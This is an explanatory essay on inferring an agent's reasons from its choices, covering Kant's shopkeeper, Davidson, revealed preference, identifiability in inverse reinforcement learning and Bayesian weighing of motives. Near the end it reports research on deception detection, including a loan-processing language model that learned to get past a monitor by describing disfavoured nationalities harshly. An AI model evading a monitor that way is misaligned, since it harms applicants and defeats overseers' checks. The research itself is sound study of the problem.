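# How to infer an agent's reasons for a choice when it cannot reliably report them

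## What it is to act for a reason, and who cannot report it

Inferring an agent's reasons means working out which consideration moved it to choose as it did, when other considerations would have led to the same choice. The agent may be a person, an animal or an AI system. Historians infer reasons when they ask why a government went to war, courts do it when they ask what a defendant was trying to achieve, and researchers do it when a language model (an AI system that produces text) does something nobody asked for. Asking the agent does not always work, because some agents cannot answer and others lie, are mistaken or give an explanation unconnected to what produced the choice.

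The standard example is a shopkeeper described by Immanuel Kant in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He keeps one fixed price for everybody, so a child buys from him as cheaply as anyone else. He might do this because he thinks it wrong to overcharge a customer who knows no better, because he likes his customers, or because he would lose their trade if word got round that he overcharged. Any of these motives would lead him to charge the same price. They are candidate motives, meaning possible reasons that fit the choice and have not yet been ruled out.

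Kant concluded that the merchant acted for his own advantage. He argued that the fair price does not show honesty, because a prudent merchant in a busy market would charge it anyway, and that we cannot assume the merchant loves his customers so equally that he favours none of them. Kant can stipulate the motive of an imaginary merchant, but the same inference about a real one would be weak. Self-interest could have produced the price without being the merchant's actual reason, since an honest merchant in the same market would have had the same interest. The philosopher Velleman makes the difficulty plainer with two shopkeepers. One gives correct change because he wants to attract more customers, while the other would rather shortchange them and refrains only because morality forbids it. Customers get the correct change from both, so they cannot tell from the change which reason a shopkeeper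 has.

The shopkeeper himself may not know either. Kant argued that experience can never settle with complete certainty whether even one dutiful act rested on duty alone. A man may examine himself as hard as he can and find no motive except duty strong enough to explain a sacrifice he made. He still cannot rule out a hidden impulse of self-love that he mistook for duty, and he has an incentive to overlook it, since people like to credit themselves with the nobler motive. Kant's claim concerns only complete certainty, which few claims about the world reach, and only the purity of a good motive. He expressed no such doubt about the merchant's selfish motive. But his reason for the claim, that we cannot observe the inner principle of an act, applies to other motives as well as duty. If it holds, it casts doubt on any claim that a person acted from one motive alone.

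### Reasons that justify, motivate and explain

The word "reason" can mean a normative reason, which favours or justifies an act, or a motivating reason, the consideration for which the agent in fact acted. An investigator who confuses the two will look for the wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the distinction with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce obesity among children, which is a normative reason for it whoever passed it. That may also be the ministers' motivating reason, or they may have passed the tax because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. A minister with shares will also talk about obesity, so an outsider who hears a good justification for the tax may learn nothing about why the minister supported it.

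Explanatory reasons are a third kind. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is not, so nothing justifies the killing. Her supposed infidelity moves Othello to act, but the killing is explained by the fact that he believes in it. That is a fact about Othello, while his own attention is on Desdemona. An explanation can be even further from anything the agent considered. A man who snaps at a caller because he is tired after a sleepless night never counted his tiredness as a reason to snap.

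Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a reason is. In *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, Alvarez (2016) defends the view that all reasons are facts against the rival view that reasons for action are mental states or mental facts. Othello is an awkward case for the first view because he killed Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. Someone trying to find out why he killed her can leave the dispute open, because on either view the task is to establish that he thought her unfaithful and that this, rather than, say, an older grudge, made him act.

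### Davidson's "because"

Most later discussion of acting for a reason starts from the account the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). In his account, a reason combines a pro-attitude, which is a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain sort, with a belief that the act in question is of that sort. Pro-attitudes include desires, moral views, economic prejudices and passing whims. A merchant who wants to keep his customers, and who believes that fair prices keep them, has a reason to charge fair prices. Davidson called this combination of attitude and belief the agent's primary reason.

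An agent can have such a pair and do the act without acting for that reason. To adapt an example of Davidson's, a man might want to lose weight, believe that exercise will make him lose weight, and exercise, but still not exercise in order to lose weight. Perhaps he goes to the gym because a colleague he likes is there on Tuesdays, and his desire to lose weight has never led him to go.

Davidson proposed that this "because" is causal, meaning that the man exercises for the reason that caused him to exercise. Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, reports that on the older view even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn that consensus, and the causal view is now dominant.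 He held that acting for a reason requires causation, but he did not claim that causation was enough to define it.

If his colleague moves to another gym, the man at the gym will stop going, however much he still wants to lose weight. This makes it hard to accept that an agent acts on every reason she has for what she does. On that view, the merchant acts on all three of his motives and there is nothing left to find. But the view also counts both of the man's motives as his reasons, and so can't explain why his going depends on one and not the other. Most people have several attitudes and beliefs that would make sense of nearly anything they do. It is worth finding out which of them an agent acted on, because what she will do once circumstances change depends on it.

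### Several reasons at once

One motive for an act need not exclude another. In *Why did they do that?*, a paper on how scholars of international relations attribute reasons, O'Mahoney (2015) describes two ways in which an act can have several motives.

Reasons are nested when each is a means to the next. O'Mahoney borrows an example from David Baldwin, in which a policymaker puts a tariff on cars. She wants Japan to export fewer cars to the United States, so as to support the price of American cars, so as to keep the American car industry alive, so as to promote the national interest. Baldwin continues the series to saving the world from atheistic communism and, finally, securing peace for one's soul in the hereafter. The policymaker could truthfully give any of these six as her reason. Evidence about one level may not answer a question about another. If she gives a speech about the national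 interest, for example, we still can't tell from it whether she cared about car prices or some other effect of the tariff. The merchant's reasons can be nested too. Kant held that securing one's own happiness is, at least indirectly, a duty, so a merchant might look after his trade out of self-interest at the lower level and out of duty at the higher one.

Reasons overlap when each directly favours the same act. A leader may find an invasion attractive because it demonstrates the country's resolve, satisfies a public that wants action and brings in resources. Perhaps only one of these motives moved her, or perhaps none was enough by itself and she invaded because of all three together. O'Mahoney suggests treating the whole set as a single complex reason, which is sensible if the motives worked only in combination. But if one of them had no effect, an observer has to consider them separately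 to tell whether she would also invade a country with no resources.

The choice may also be overdetermined, meaning that each motive was enough on its own. For example, a merchant might be honest enough to keep the fair price even at a loss, and interested enough in trade to keep it even if he had no conscience. A natural check is the but-for test, under which a motive made a difference only if the agent would have chosen otherwise without it, all else being the same. Removing either of the merchant's motives alone would leave the price unchanged, so by this test neither made a difference, although together they account for the price.

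Kant gives an example with a similar problem. A man helps others because he enjoys their happiness. Then his own grief leaves him without sympathy, but he keeps helping from duty alone. This shows that duty can motivate him to help without sympathy, but not that it motivated him while he still felt sympathy.

### Why nobody can simply look

Davidson thought that one could find a cause without a law of behaviour. Someone who sees a rock break a window can be certain that it did, even if she cannot predict which blows will break which windows. But we cannot directly perceive what someone else is thinking, which O'Mahoney calls the fundamental problem of reason attribution. A woman who breaks off a conversation can tell by introspection whether she did so because she was late for a meeting or because she was bored. Her colleague, who saw her leave, has only her conduct and words to go on. Introspection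 here means a way of learning about one's own mental states that an outside observer with the same behavioural data does not have.

Some philosophers reply that people perceive one another's minds directly, in a face or a gesture, without inference. O'Mahoney grants that humans are surprisingly good at reading each other, but he tells a story about Thérèse of Lisieux, the Catholic saint. Everything one nun in her convent did annoyed her, and Thérèse took care to be unusually kind to the nun because she thought it would please God. The two met every day, and the nun correctly perceived the kindness, but she never guessed that she annoyed Thérèse or why Thérèse was kind to her. She once asked, beaming, what Thérèse found so attractive in her.

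According to O'Mahoney, scholars deal with the problem by assuming a reason, doing without reasons, or using evidence to choose between possible reasons.

Assuming a reason means positing a motive that makes the act comprehensible and explaining the act by it. A leader who signs a cease-fire might want peace, or might want to rest her troops before attacking again, and either motive makes equally good sense of the signature. Either assumption gives the analyst *an* explanation, which O'Mahoney distinguishes from *the* explanation, and only plausibility can favour one assumption over the other. The verdict on Kant's merchant, taken as an inference, was of this kind. The method is useful because working out what a motive would imply is hard, and sometimes no evidence survives. Its weakness is that a motive can make excellent sense of behaviour without having caused it. The theory of audience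 costs, for example, has been used since 1994 to explain how leaders make their threats believable: they expose themselves to political damage at home if they back down. The idea solved several puzzles. But in 2012 Trachtenberg examined whether leaders in real crises had made this calculation, and found that audience costs had not motivated them in the cases he studied. Snyder and Borghard had already found hardly any evidence of it in crises after 1945.

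A more modest approach is to explain behavior without reasons. O'Mahoney says an explanation avoids reasons if it is compatible with either of two reasons that could not both be true. Suppose mountainous terrain makes civil wars last longer because rebels can hide there. The rebels may be gathering strength for more fighting, or they may want to surrender but must first hide from an army intent on killing them. The terrain would explain the length of the war in both cases. But rebels who want to keep fighting may well refuse a settlement that rebels who want to surrender would accept, and the terrain won't help a mediator tell them apart. Explanations that avoid reasons also don't uncover motives that nobody suspected. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, for instance, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger acted with their secret diplomacy with China in mind, a motive that others at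 the time found unthinkable.

The remaining approach is to use evidence of what the agent said, what else it did, and what incentives it had. Unlike the other two approaches, this one can support the claim that this agent did this particular thing for this reason. O'Mahoney prefers the reason that fits several unrelated kinds of evidence, and he argues that scholars in his field distrust statements too much. He points out that a blanket refusal to believe what people say about their motives itself relies on a claim about their motives, that they want to mislead.

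### Four ways a report can fail

When we ask an agent why it made a choice, we assume, as Wiland (2015) puts it in *Reasons for action*, that someone who acts for a reason typically knows that reason in a distinctively first-personal way. If so, a self-report (whatever the agent says about why it chose) contains information that no bystander has. The assumption can fail at several points between the choice and the report.

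Some agents cannot report their reasons at all. An infant who pushes away a spoon may be full, dislike the taste or want to hold the spoon herself, but she has no words to say which. Animals never acquire the words. The dead may leave papers, but nobody can ask them what they meant. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, Stanley Hornbeck, a senior official at the US State Department, wrote that refusing to recognise the conquest would show that the powers "mean business" and would give an existing treaty "teeth". Several historians took this as proof that he expected the policy to work. O'Mahoney points out that Hornbeck himself put those phrases in quotation marks and wrote elsewhere that the policy would be relatively useless. He was probably answering critics in the press, but nobody can now ask him to confirm it.

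An agent who can speak may lie. The Holy Roman Emperor Charles V announced that he was making war on Hesse and Saxony, two Protestant states, because they had broken the peace against the Duke of Brunswick. He wrote to his sister that this was a pretext, meant to divide his opponents for the time being, and that the real issue was religion. O'Mahoney does not think private letters are generally more honest, since people keep up appearances with their families too. This letter deserves belief because in it Charles both contradicts his proclamation and explains the purpose of the lie.

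An agent can honestly report the wrong reason. The woman who broke off the conversation may say in good faith that she left because she had a meeting. She did have one, but she would have risked being late to it for a more interesting talker, and her actual reason for leaving was boredom. She had both reasons and misidentified the one she acted on, so Davidson's gap between having a reason and acting on it can mislead the agent herself. She may also have had a motive for the error, since people deny reasons that would lower their opinion of themselves, as O'Mahoney notes and Kant suspected.

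The remaining case is confabulation, in which someone sincerely explains their own choice but the explanation is not based on what caused it. In the starkest examples, which O'Mahoney takes from work by William Hirstein, people give reasons for things they never did, so there was no cause for the explanation to draw on. Confabulated reports can still be true. Suppose a man has no access to why he took an umbrella, and unwittingly falls back on what usually makes people take umbrellas. He will say that it looked like rain, and most of the time he will be right, but he will have told his listener nothing the listener could not have guessed.

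Language models may belong here, although it is unclear whether the word "sincere" applies to them. A model that has ranked one job applicant above another will fluently explain its choice if asked. A reader cannot tell from the wording whether the explanation draws on whatever inside the model determined the ranking, or only on patterns in the many reasons for hiring people that appear in its training text.

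## What a choice shows and what it leaves open

An investigator who cannot rely on the agent's own account can still list the motives that would have led to the choice and ask, for each pair, whether any observation could distinguish them. A motive is identifiable if some possible observation would distinguish it from the others. Many motives are not identifiable from the kind of data available, and collecting more of the same data does not help.

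### Belief and desire

In Davidson's account, a reason combines a pro-attitude with a belief, and a choice usually depends on both. Suppose a woman pays 10 for a raffle ticket whenever her estimated chance of winning, multiplied by the value she puts on the prize, is more than 10. She might think she has a 0.2 chance of winning something worth 60 to her, or a 0.6 chance of winning something worth 20. Both products are 12, so she buys either way, and an onlooker can't tell whether she is keen on the prize or confident of winning it.

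The onlooker learns nothing more by watching her buy the same ticket every week. He learns a little more if the price rises. She will stop buying once it reaches 12, so he will know the exact product of her chance of winning and the prize's worth to her, but every pair of numbers that multiplies to 12 will still fit. He can separate the two explanations by offering her the prize outright for 30, because her chance of winning then no longer affects the decision. She will accept if the prize is worth 60 to her and refuse if it is worth 20.

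Someone who knows what an agent values can infer what it believes from its choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two treatments and is scored on curing the patient. A hidden variable, either 0 or 1, determines which treatment works. The experimenter varies the probability that it is 1 and watches which treatment the agent chooses. An agent that chooses optimally switches treatments at the probability where it expects equally good results from both, so the experimenter can set the two expected results equal and solve for the agent's estimates of how well the treatments work. For example, suppose the first treatment can help only when the variable is 1 and the second only when it is 0. An agent that switches at a probability of 0.25 must think the first treatment is three times as effective as the second, because it values a one-in-four chance that the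 first can help as much as a three-in-four chance that the second can.

When an observer knows neither the agent's belief nor its desire, even opposite desires can explain the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular tens, which is unlikely. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want money and believe, given the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. She wants to win in the first case and lose in the second, but calling makes sense in both because her belief about Bob's hand also differs. Armstrong and Mindermann note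 that in practice we could find out which explanation is right by watching how she plays when she knows what Bob is holding.

Without some such change in what the observer sees, no method of inference will work. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two worlds would produce the same records of a person's behaviour with the same probabilities, but the person would prefer a different action in each. A method that uses only the records must give each answer with the same probability in both worlds. If it picks the right action for the first world 70 per cent of the time, it can pick the right one for the second at most 30 per cent of the time. So in at least one of the worlds it is wrong at least half the time. A longer record of the same sort does not change this. The proof does not apply if the person reliably states a preference,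 if someone intervenes in the situation, or if there are good grounds for excluding one of the worlds.

### Revealed preference and the last apple

Economists have tried to do without motives. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour based on purchases instead of any measure of satisfaction. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. She is consistent if she never later buys the second when she could afford the first. Given enough consistent purchases, an economist can say a good deal about what she will buy at new prices without asking what she likes about the goods.

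This is an achievement, but a ranking of options does not show why the agent ranks them that way. Kant's merchant ranks the fair price above a higher one whether he acts from honesty, affection or self-interest. The theory also assumes that people choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as an approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to reach a goal she could have reached did not necessarily want to fail.

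Amartya Sen objected to the consistency condition itself in "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993). A guest at a dinner finds one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If there were two apples, she would take one. By Samuelson's condition she has contradicted herself, since she would choose nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other, but her reason is easy to understand. In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because she has learned something about the acquaintance from the offer.

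An economist can restore consistency by describing the options more finely, so that "the last apple" and "an apple with another left over" count as different options. But to do this he must already know that the guest cares about leaving an apple for others, which he did not learn from her choices. If he may redescribe the options whenever the menu changes, the consistency condition excludes nothing, because no set of choices will count as inconsistent. Sen's example is still useful for finding motives. A guest who dislikes apples will refuse one whether the basket holds one or two, so we can distinguish politeness from dislike by adding a second apple.

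### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for agents that make long sequences of choices. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that economists independently developed closely related mathematics. They also show that an obstacle in both fields is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

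They also describe a case in which the answer matters. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data cannot show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences from the Danish car market and then simulated other tax rates. They concluded that lowering the tax on cars and raising the one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, increase revenue and reduce carbon emissions. Such a forecast depends on finding the drivers' actual preferences, because a wrong set might explain everything they did under the old tax and still mispredict what they would do under the new one.

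In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a given pattern of behaviour. The agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state it can take certain actions, and each action leads to other states with known probabilities. Its policy is the rule that gives its action in every state. It cares less about later rewards, which it multiplies by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. Let R be the list of rewards for being in each state. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from state to state if the agent follows its policy, and let Q be the same table if it takes some other action instead. The policy is the best one available if and only if, for every alternative action,

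(P − Q)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP)⁻¹R adds up all the discounted rewards that the agent can expect from each state onwards if it keeps to its policy. The whole condition requires that the agent could never do better by taking a different action once and then going back to its policy.

If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero for any policy, so the condition always holds. The same is true if every state has the same reward. Any action is optimal for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so no amount of observed behaviour can rule out the possibility that the agent doesn't care about anything.

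Some ambiguity about an agent's rewards is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what the agent will do. They also give an example of ambiguity that matters. An agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may want only to reach x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and go through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations predict the same movements in this maze. In a maze with different walls, they can predict different movements, because an agent rewarded at y may settle for y if x is far enough away.

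Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among the rewards that fit the observed actions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the two main ones. The first is to choose a reward under which the observed actions beat the next-best actions by a wide margin, and the second is to choose small rewards in few states. These rules produce a usable answer, and in the maze the second would favour the explanation based only on x. But that preference comes from the researcher, and the agent may still care about y.

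How often a slightly erratic agent picks each action shows how much better it finds one action than another, but these frequencies don't determine its rewards. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume an agent whose choices follow a known formula that favours better actions without always selecting the best. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k unknown rewards. The observed frequencies supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, since the frequencies in each state add up to one, which leaves n numbers undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that, whatever long-run prospects are assigned to the n states, some reward produces the observed behaviour.

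The observer can't distinguish here between the reward an agent gets from an action and the reward it expects the action to lead to. A student who attends every lecture may enjoy lectures or may want the degree. These two rewards are the mathematical form of the nested reasons in the previous section.

### An agent that wants the opposite

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses well or makes mistakes of a known kind. Real people make many kinds of mistakes, and an observer doesn't know in advance which ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore divide an agent into a reward, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

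A shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what he does in each situation. He may be perfectly anti-rational, hating what he does but always choosing the action he likes least. Or he may have no preferences and follow a rule that sets the same price regardless. He would charge the same prices under all three descriptions. The second description reverses both the preferences in the first and the way he acts on them, so the reversals cancel out.

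Preferring the simplest description, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, would not rule out the last two, strange as they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit must together generate the behaviour, so a program for them can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The strange descriptions are hardly any longer than that, so they are among the simplest that fit. To build the anti-rational shopkeeper, for example, one can take the behaviour, give a reward of −1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, and have the planner choose the lowest reward.

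A sensible description of a person is probably longer, since it has to record which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment, people changed how much they were willing to pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include details like these. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any sensible description also gives another description that is almost exactly as simple, in which the person wants the opposite.

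Armstrong and Mindermann prove only part of this argument. They show that the strange descriptions are simple, and that the reversed one is about as simple as the original, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language to make the sensible description the shortest, but then the problem would be how to choose the language. They conjecture that sensible descriptions are complex, and argue for this only informally, because nobody has defined "sensible" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

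More observation doesn't solve this problem, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, including any test. If the woman with the raffle ticket refuses to buy the prize outright for 30, we conclude that it is worth less than 30 to her. But if she always chose the option she liked less, her refusal would show that it was worth *more* than 30. We ignore that possibility because we assume people don't choose that way, and the raffle has not confirmed that assumption.

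All the descriptions make the same predictions about the shopkeeper, so someone who only wants to know what he will charge tomorrow can use any of them. But the differences between them matter to anyone who wants to help the agent or hold him responsible. For example, a robot assistant that accepted the reversed description of its owner would try to bring about what she most wanted to avoid.

### How much an observer can recover

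People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. They must therefore share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these assumptions cannot come from observation alone, but they do not conclude that we can never know what others want. They propose finding the smallest set of such assumptions that would let us infer people's wishes from the data.

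How much we can infer about an agent's preferences from its choices depends on what we assume about how it chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning how to get what it wants. If we assume only that in the long run it does about as well as it could have done, we can find its favourite action in each state, but generally not how it ranks the others. If we also assume that it makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose a little, according to a particular formula, we can estimate its whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often it has visited each state. For example, if a diner orders fish every night, we learn only that she likes it best. If she orders fish on six nights, lamb on three and tripe on one, we also have evidence that she prefers lamb to tripe, if we are right to treat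 those two choices as mistakes of this kind.

But the formula can be wrong. A man who has decided to quit smoking but smokes every day makes the same mistake each time, so an observer who assumes that mistakes are random will infer that he does not want to quit. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out which false assumptions of this kind the common methods can tolerate. It also concludes that, outside very narrow domains, removing all the ambiguity or all the error in the assumptions will never be realistic.

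A second way to learn more about an agent's reward is to watch it in more than one environment. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can arrange the environment freely can find the reward as precisely as she likes, apart from the choice of units. She first has the agent choose between pairs of states until she finds its best and worst. For each other state, she then offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In simulated mazes where the best square had a reward of 10, the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

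Cao and colleagues reach a similar result for their erratic agent. An observer can recover its reward up to a constant by seeing it act in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience. In the student's case, an observer would want to know whether she still went to lectures after learning that they no longer counted towards the degree.

These results hold only if the agent wants the same things in every environment, and Sen's dinner guest shows how that can fail. If an experimenter changed only the number of apples, she would find that the value of an apple to the guest had changed too, unless her description of the states included manners. The results also assume that the agent chooses rationally or errs in the way the formula specifies, so they don't resolve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

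An observer without strong assumptions or new environments can still sometimes narrow down the answer without settling it. Economists and statisticians call this partial identification. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. We know the system's goal, and we know that it is right about how the treatments work in its usual patients. B helps 60 per cent of them and A helps 40 per cent. The system then meets patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

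Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that the system might have, which agree completely about the usual patients. Under the first, B will help 80 per cent of the new patients and A will help 20 per cent. Under the second, B will help 40 per cent and A will help 80 per cent. The system's past behaviour doesn't show which set it holds, so we don't know which treatment it will choose. The data do limit B's advantage over A, as the system sees it, to between −40 and +80 percentage points, when in principle it could have been anywhere from −100 to +100. If both ends of that range had been above zero, we could have said that the system would not choose A, without knowing exactly what it believed. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal whether an AI system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

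Researchers get such ranges in other settings too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives inequalities from an agent's choices in several environments and reports all the utilities that satisfy them. Chatbot developers commonly estimate a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), these choices only partially identify the reward and carry information only about the kinds of answers people compared.

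### Weighing the shopkeeper's motives

Once an observer has listed the candidate reasons and found data that could separate them, Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how far the data favour one over another. The odds of one candidate against a second after an observation are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the observation is under the first candidate than under the second. Ramachandran and Amir apply the rule to inverse reinforcement learning, where it gives a probability for every possible reward instead of a single best guess.

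Suppose a shopkeeper acts either from duty or from self-interest, and the two are equally likely at first. When other customers can see the price, he charges a fair one with probability 0.95, say, whichever motive he has. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay even no matter how many of these fair prices we observe. Now suppose we learn about a sale he thought nobody would hear of, perhaps to a traveller who didn't know the local prices and would never be back. The probability that he charges a fair price is still 0.95 if he acts from duty, but only 0.30 if he acts from self-interest.

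He charges the traveller the fair price. The ratio is 0.95 to 0.30, or about 3.2 to 1, which makes the probability of duty 0.76. After three such sales, the ratios multiply to about 32 to 1, and the probability of duty is 0.97. Even a thousand sales in which both motives predict the same price would not have raised it.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.30, which we made up. A cautious self-interested shopkeeper might worry that travellers talk, and charge the fair price 80 per cent of the time even when he thinks nobody is watching. Three fair prices would then raise the probability of duty only to 0.63. We would need some evidence of how self-interested shopkeepers behave when they think they are unobserved before putting much trust in a calculation like this.

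The calculation also assumes that self-interest and duty are the only possible reasons. A shopkeeper who has charged the same price for twenty years may now do so out of habit. Habit predicts a fair price for the traveller with probability 0.95, the same as duty. Let the starting probabilities be 0.5 for self-interest, 0.25 for duty and 0.25 for habit.

| | At the start | After three unobserved fair prices |
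|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Duty | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Habit | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The three sales still count heavily against self-interest. But the probability of duty is now 0.48 instead of 0.97, and further sales of this kind can never raise it above 0.5, because duty and habit predict them equally well. In the first calculation, duty gained all the probability that self-interest lost only because it was the only other motive considered. That calculation also left out affection, which Kant did mention and which would keep prices fair even when nobody is looking.

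### Motives missing from the list

The data favour one candidate motive over another by the same ratio whatever else is on the list. But the probability of any one motive depends on the whole list, and the calculation doesn't show when a motive is missing. An investigator can set aside some probability for "a motive I haven't thought of", but she then has to say how strongly this unknown motive would predict the choice, and she has no good way to do so. It is therefore safer to report that the evidence counts against self-interest than that the shopkeeper acted from duty.

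Observers often overlook explanations that involve no deliberation. Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, discusses villages in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Mothers in the same village mostly followed the same practice on breastfeeding, but practices varied widely between regions, and more infants died where fewer mothers breastfed. He argues that most of the women simply copied those around them, to their own sorrow. Someone who assumed that parents act on good reasons would instead look for a benefit that outweighed the deaths. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that explaining someone's action does not require presenting her as rational.

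Social pressure is another possible explanation. One woman who had moved to Bavaria from northern Germany was condemned and threatened because of how she fed her child. Grüne-Yanoff thinks pressure doesn't explain most mothers' behaviour, partly because there are few such cases. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because if threats kept women from breaking the custom, few would be threatened for breaking it. He also points out that the custom persisted even though villagers could see that fewer infants died elsewhere. But women would have kept to it whether they were copying their neighbours or afraid of them, so its persistence doesn't show which was the reason.

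Researchers who study deception in AI systems face a similar list of possible explanations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The paper also discusses a language model that other researchers had trained to process loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor.

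The model might have been planning to conceal what it was doing, or it might have developed a reflex of writing harshly about certain nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely at the outset because the training task was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle the question. They add two more possible explanations for cases where a model tells someone something false. If the prompt describes a deceptive character, the model may be playing that part without intending to mislead anyone. The prompt may also have changed what the model believes, in which case it is being honest.

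### How ordinary observers do it

Psychologists have asked whether people reason in roughly this way when they intuitively infer motives from behaviour. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this in "Action Understanding as Inverse Planning" (2009). Participants watched a figure move around a simple maze containing three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was at various points. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a model that assumes the figure tends to take efficient routes. The model calculates how probable the observed path would be for each goal, then applies Bayes' rule. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning because it runs a model of planning backwards, from the action to the goal.

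In the first experiment, a version of the model in which the figure could change goals along the way matched people's ratings with a correlation above 0.9. This is good evidence about how people infer goals, but it doesn't show that they infer them correctly, because the animated figures had no goals. The participants could also see all three possible goals, so they never had to think of one themselves.

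In the early 1970s the social psychologist Harold Kelley formulated the discounting principle, according to which people give less weight to one possible cause of an action when another plausible cause is also present. Most of us think a shopkeeper a little less honest once we learn that his fair prices are good for trade. Kant's refusal to credit such a shopkeeper with honesty is an extreme case of discounting.

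Discounting is reasonable only up to a point. Suppose now that the shopkeeper can have both motives. He is honest with probability 0.5 and, independently, has a commercial interest in fair prices with probability 0.5. Either motive is enough to make him charge a fair price, and with neither he overcharges. Once we see a fair price, the probability that he is honest rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If we then learn that he has a commercial interest, it falls back to 0.5. The interest is enough to explain the price, so the price is no longer evidence about his honesty, but we have no reason to think him less honest than we did at the start.

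People also make the opposite mistake. In an experiment that Edward Jones and Victor Harris published in 1967, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when they knew that the writers had been told which side to take, they tended to think that those who had defended Castro were more favourable to him. The instruction was enough to explain the essays, so the participants should have inferred less from them about the writers' views.

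## Changing the situation so that the motives predict different choices

The man in the earlier gym example may go to lose weight or to see the colleague who is there on Tuesdays. Suppose she switches to Thursdays. If he goes for her company, he will probably switch too, but if he goes to lose weight, he has no reason to. This is a separating test, a situation in which the candidate motives predict different choices.

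To build such a test, an investigator changes something that is relevant to one motive but not to its rivals, and keeps the rest of the situation the same. The colleague's timetable is a good choice because it doesn't affect the man's weight. The test would be worse if she moved to another gym, because that gym might be more expensive or further away, so he might stay where he was even if he had only ever gone to see her.

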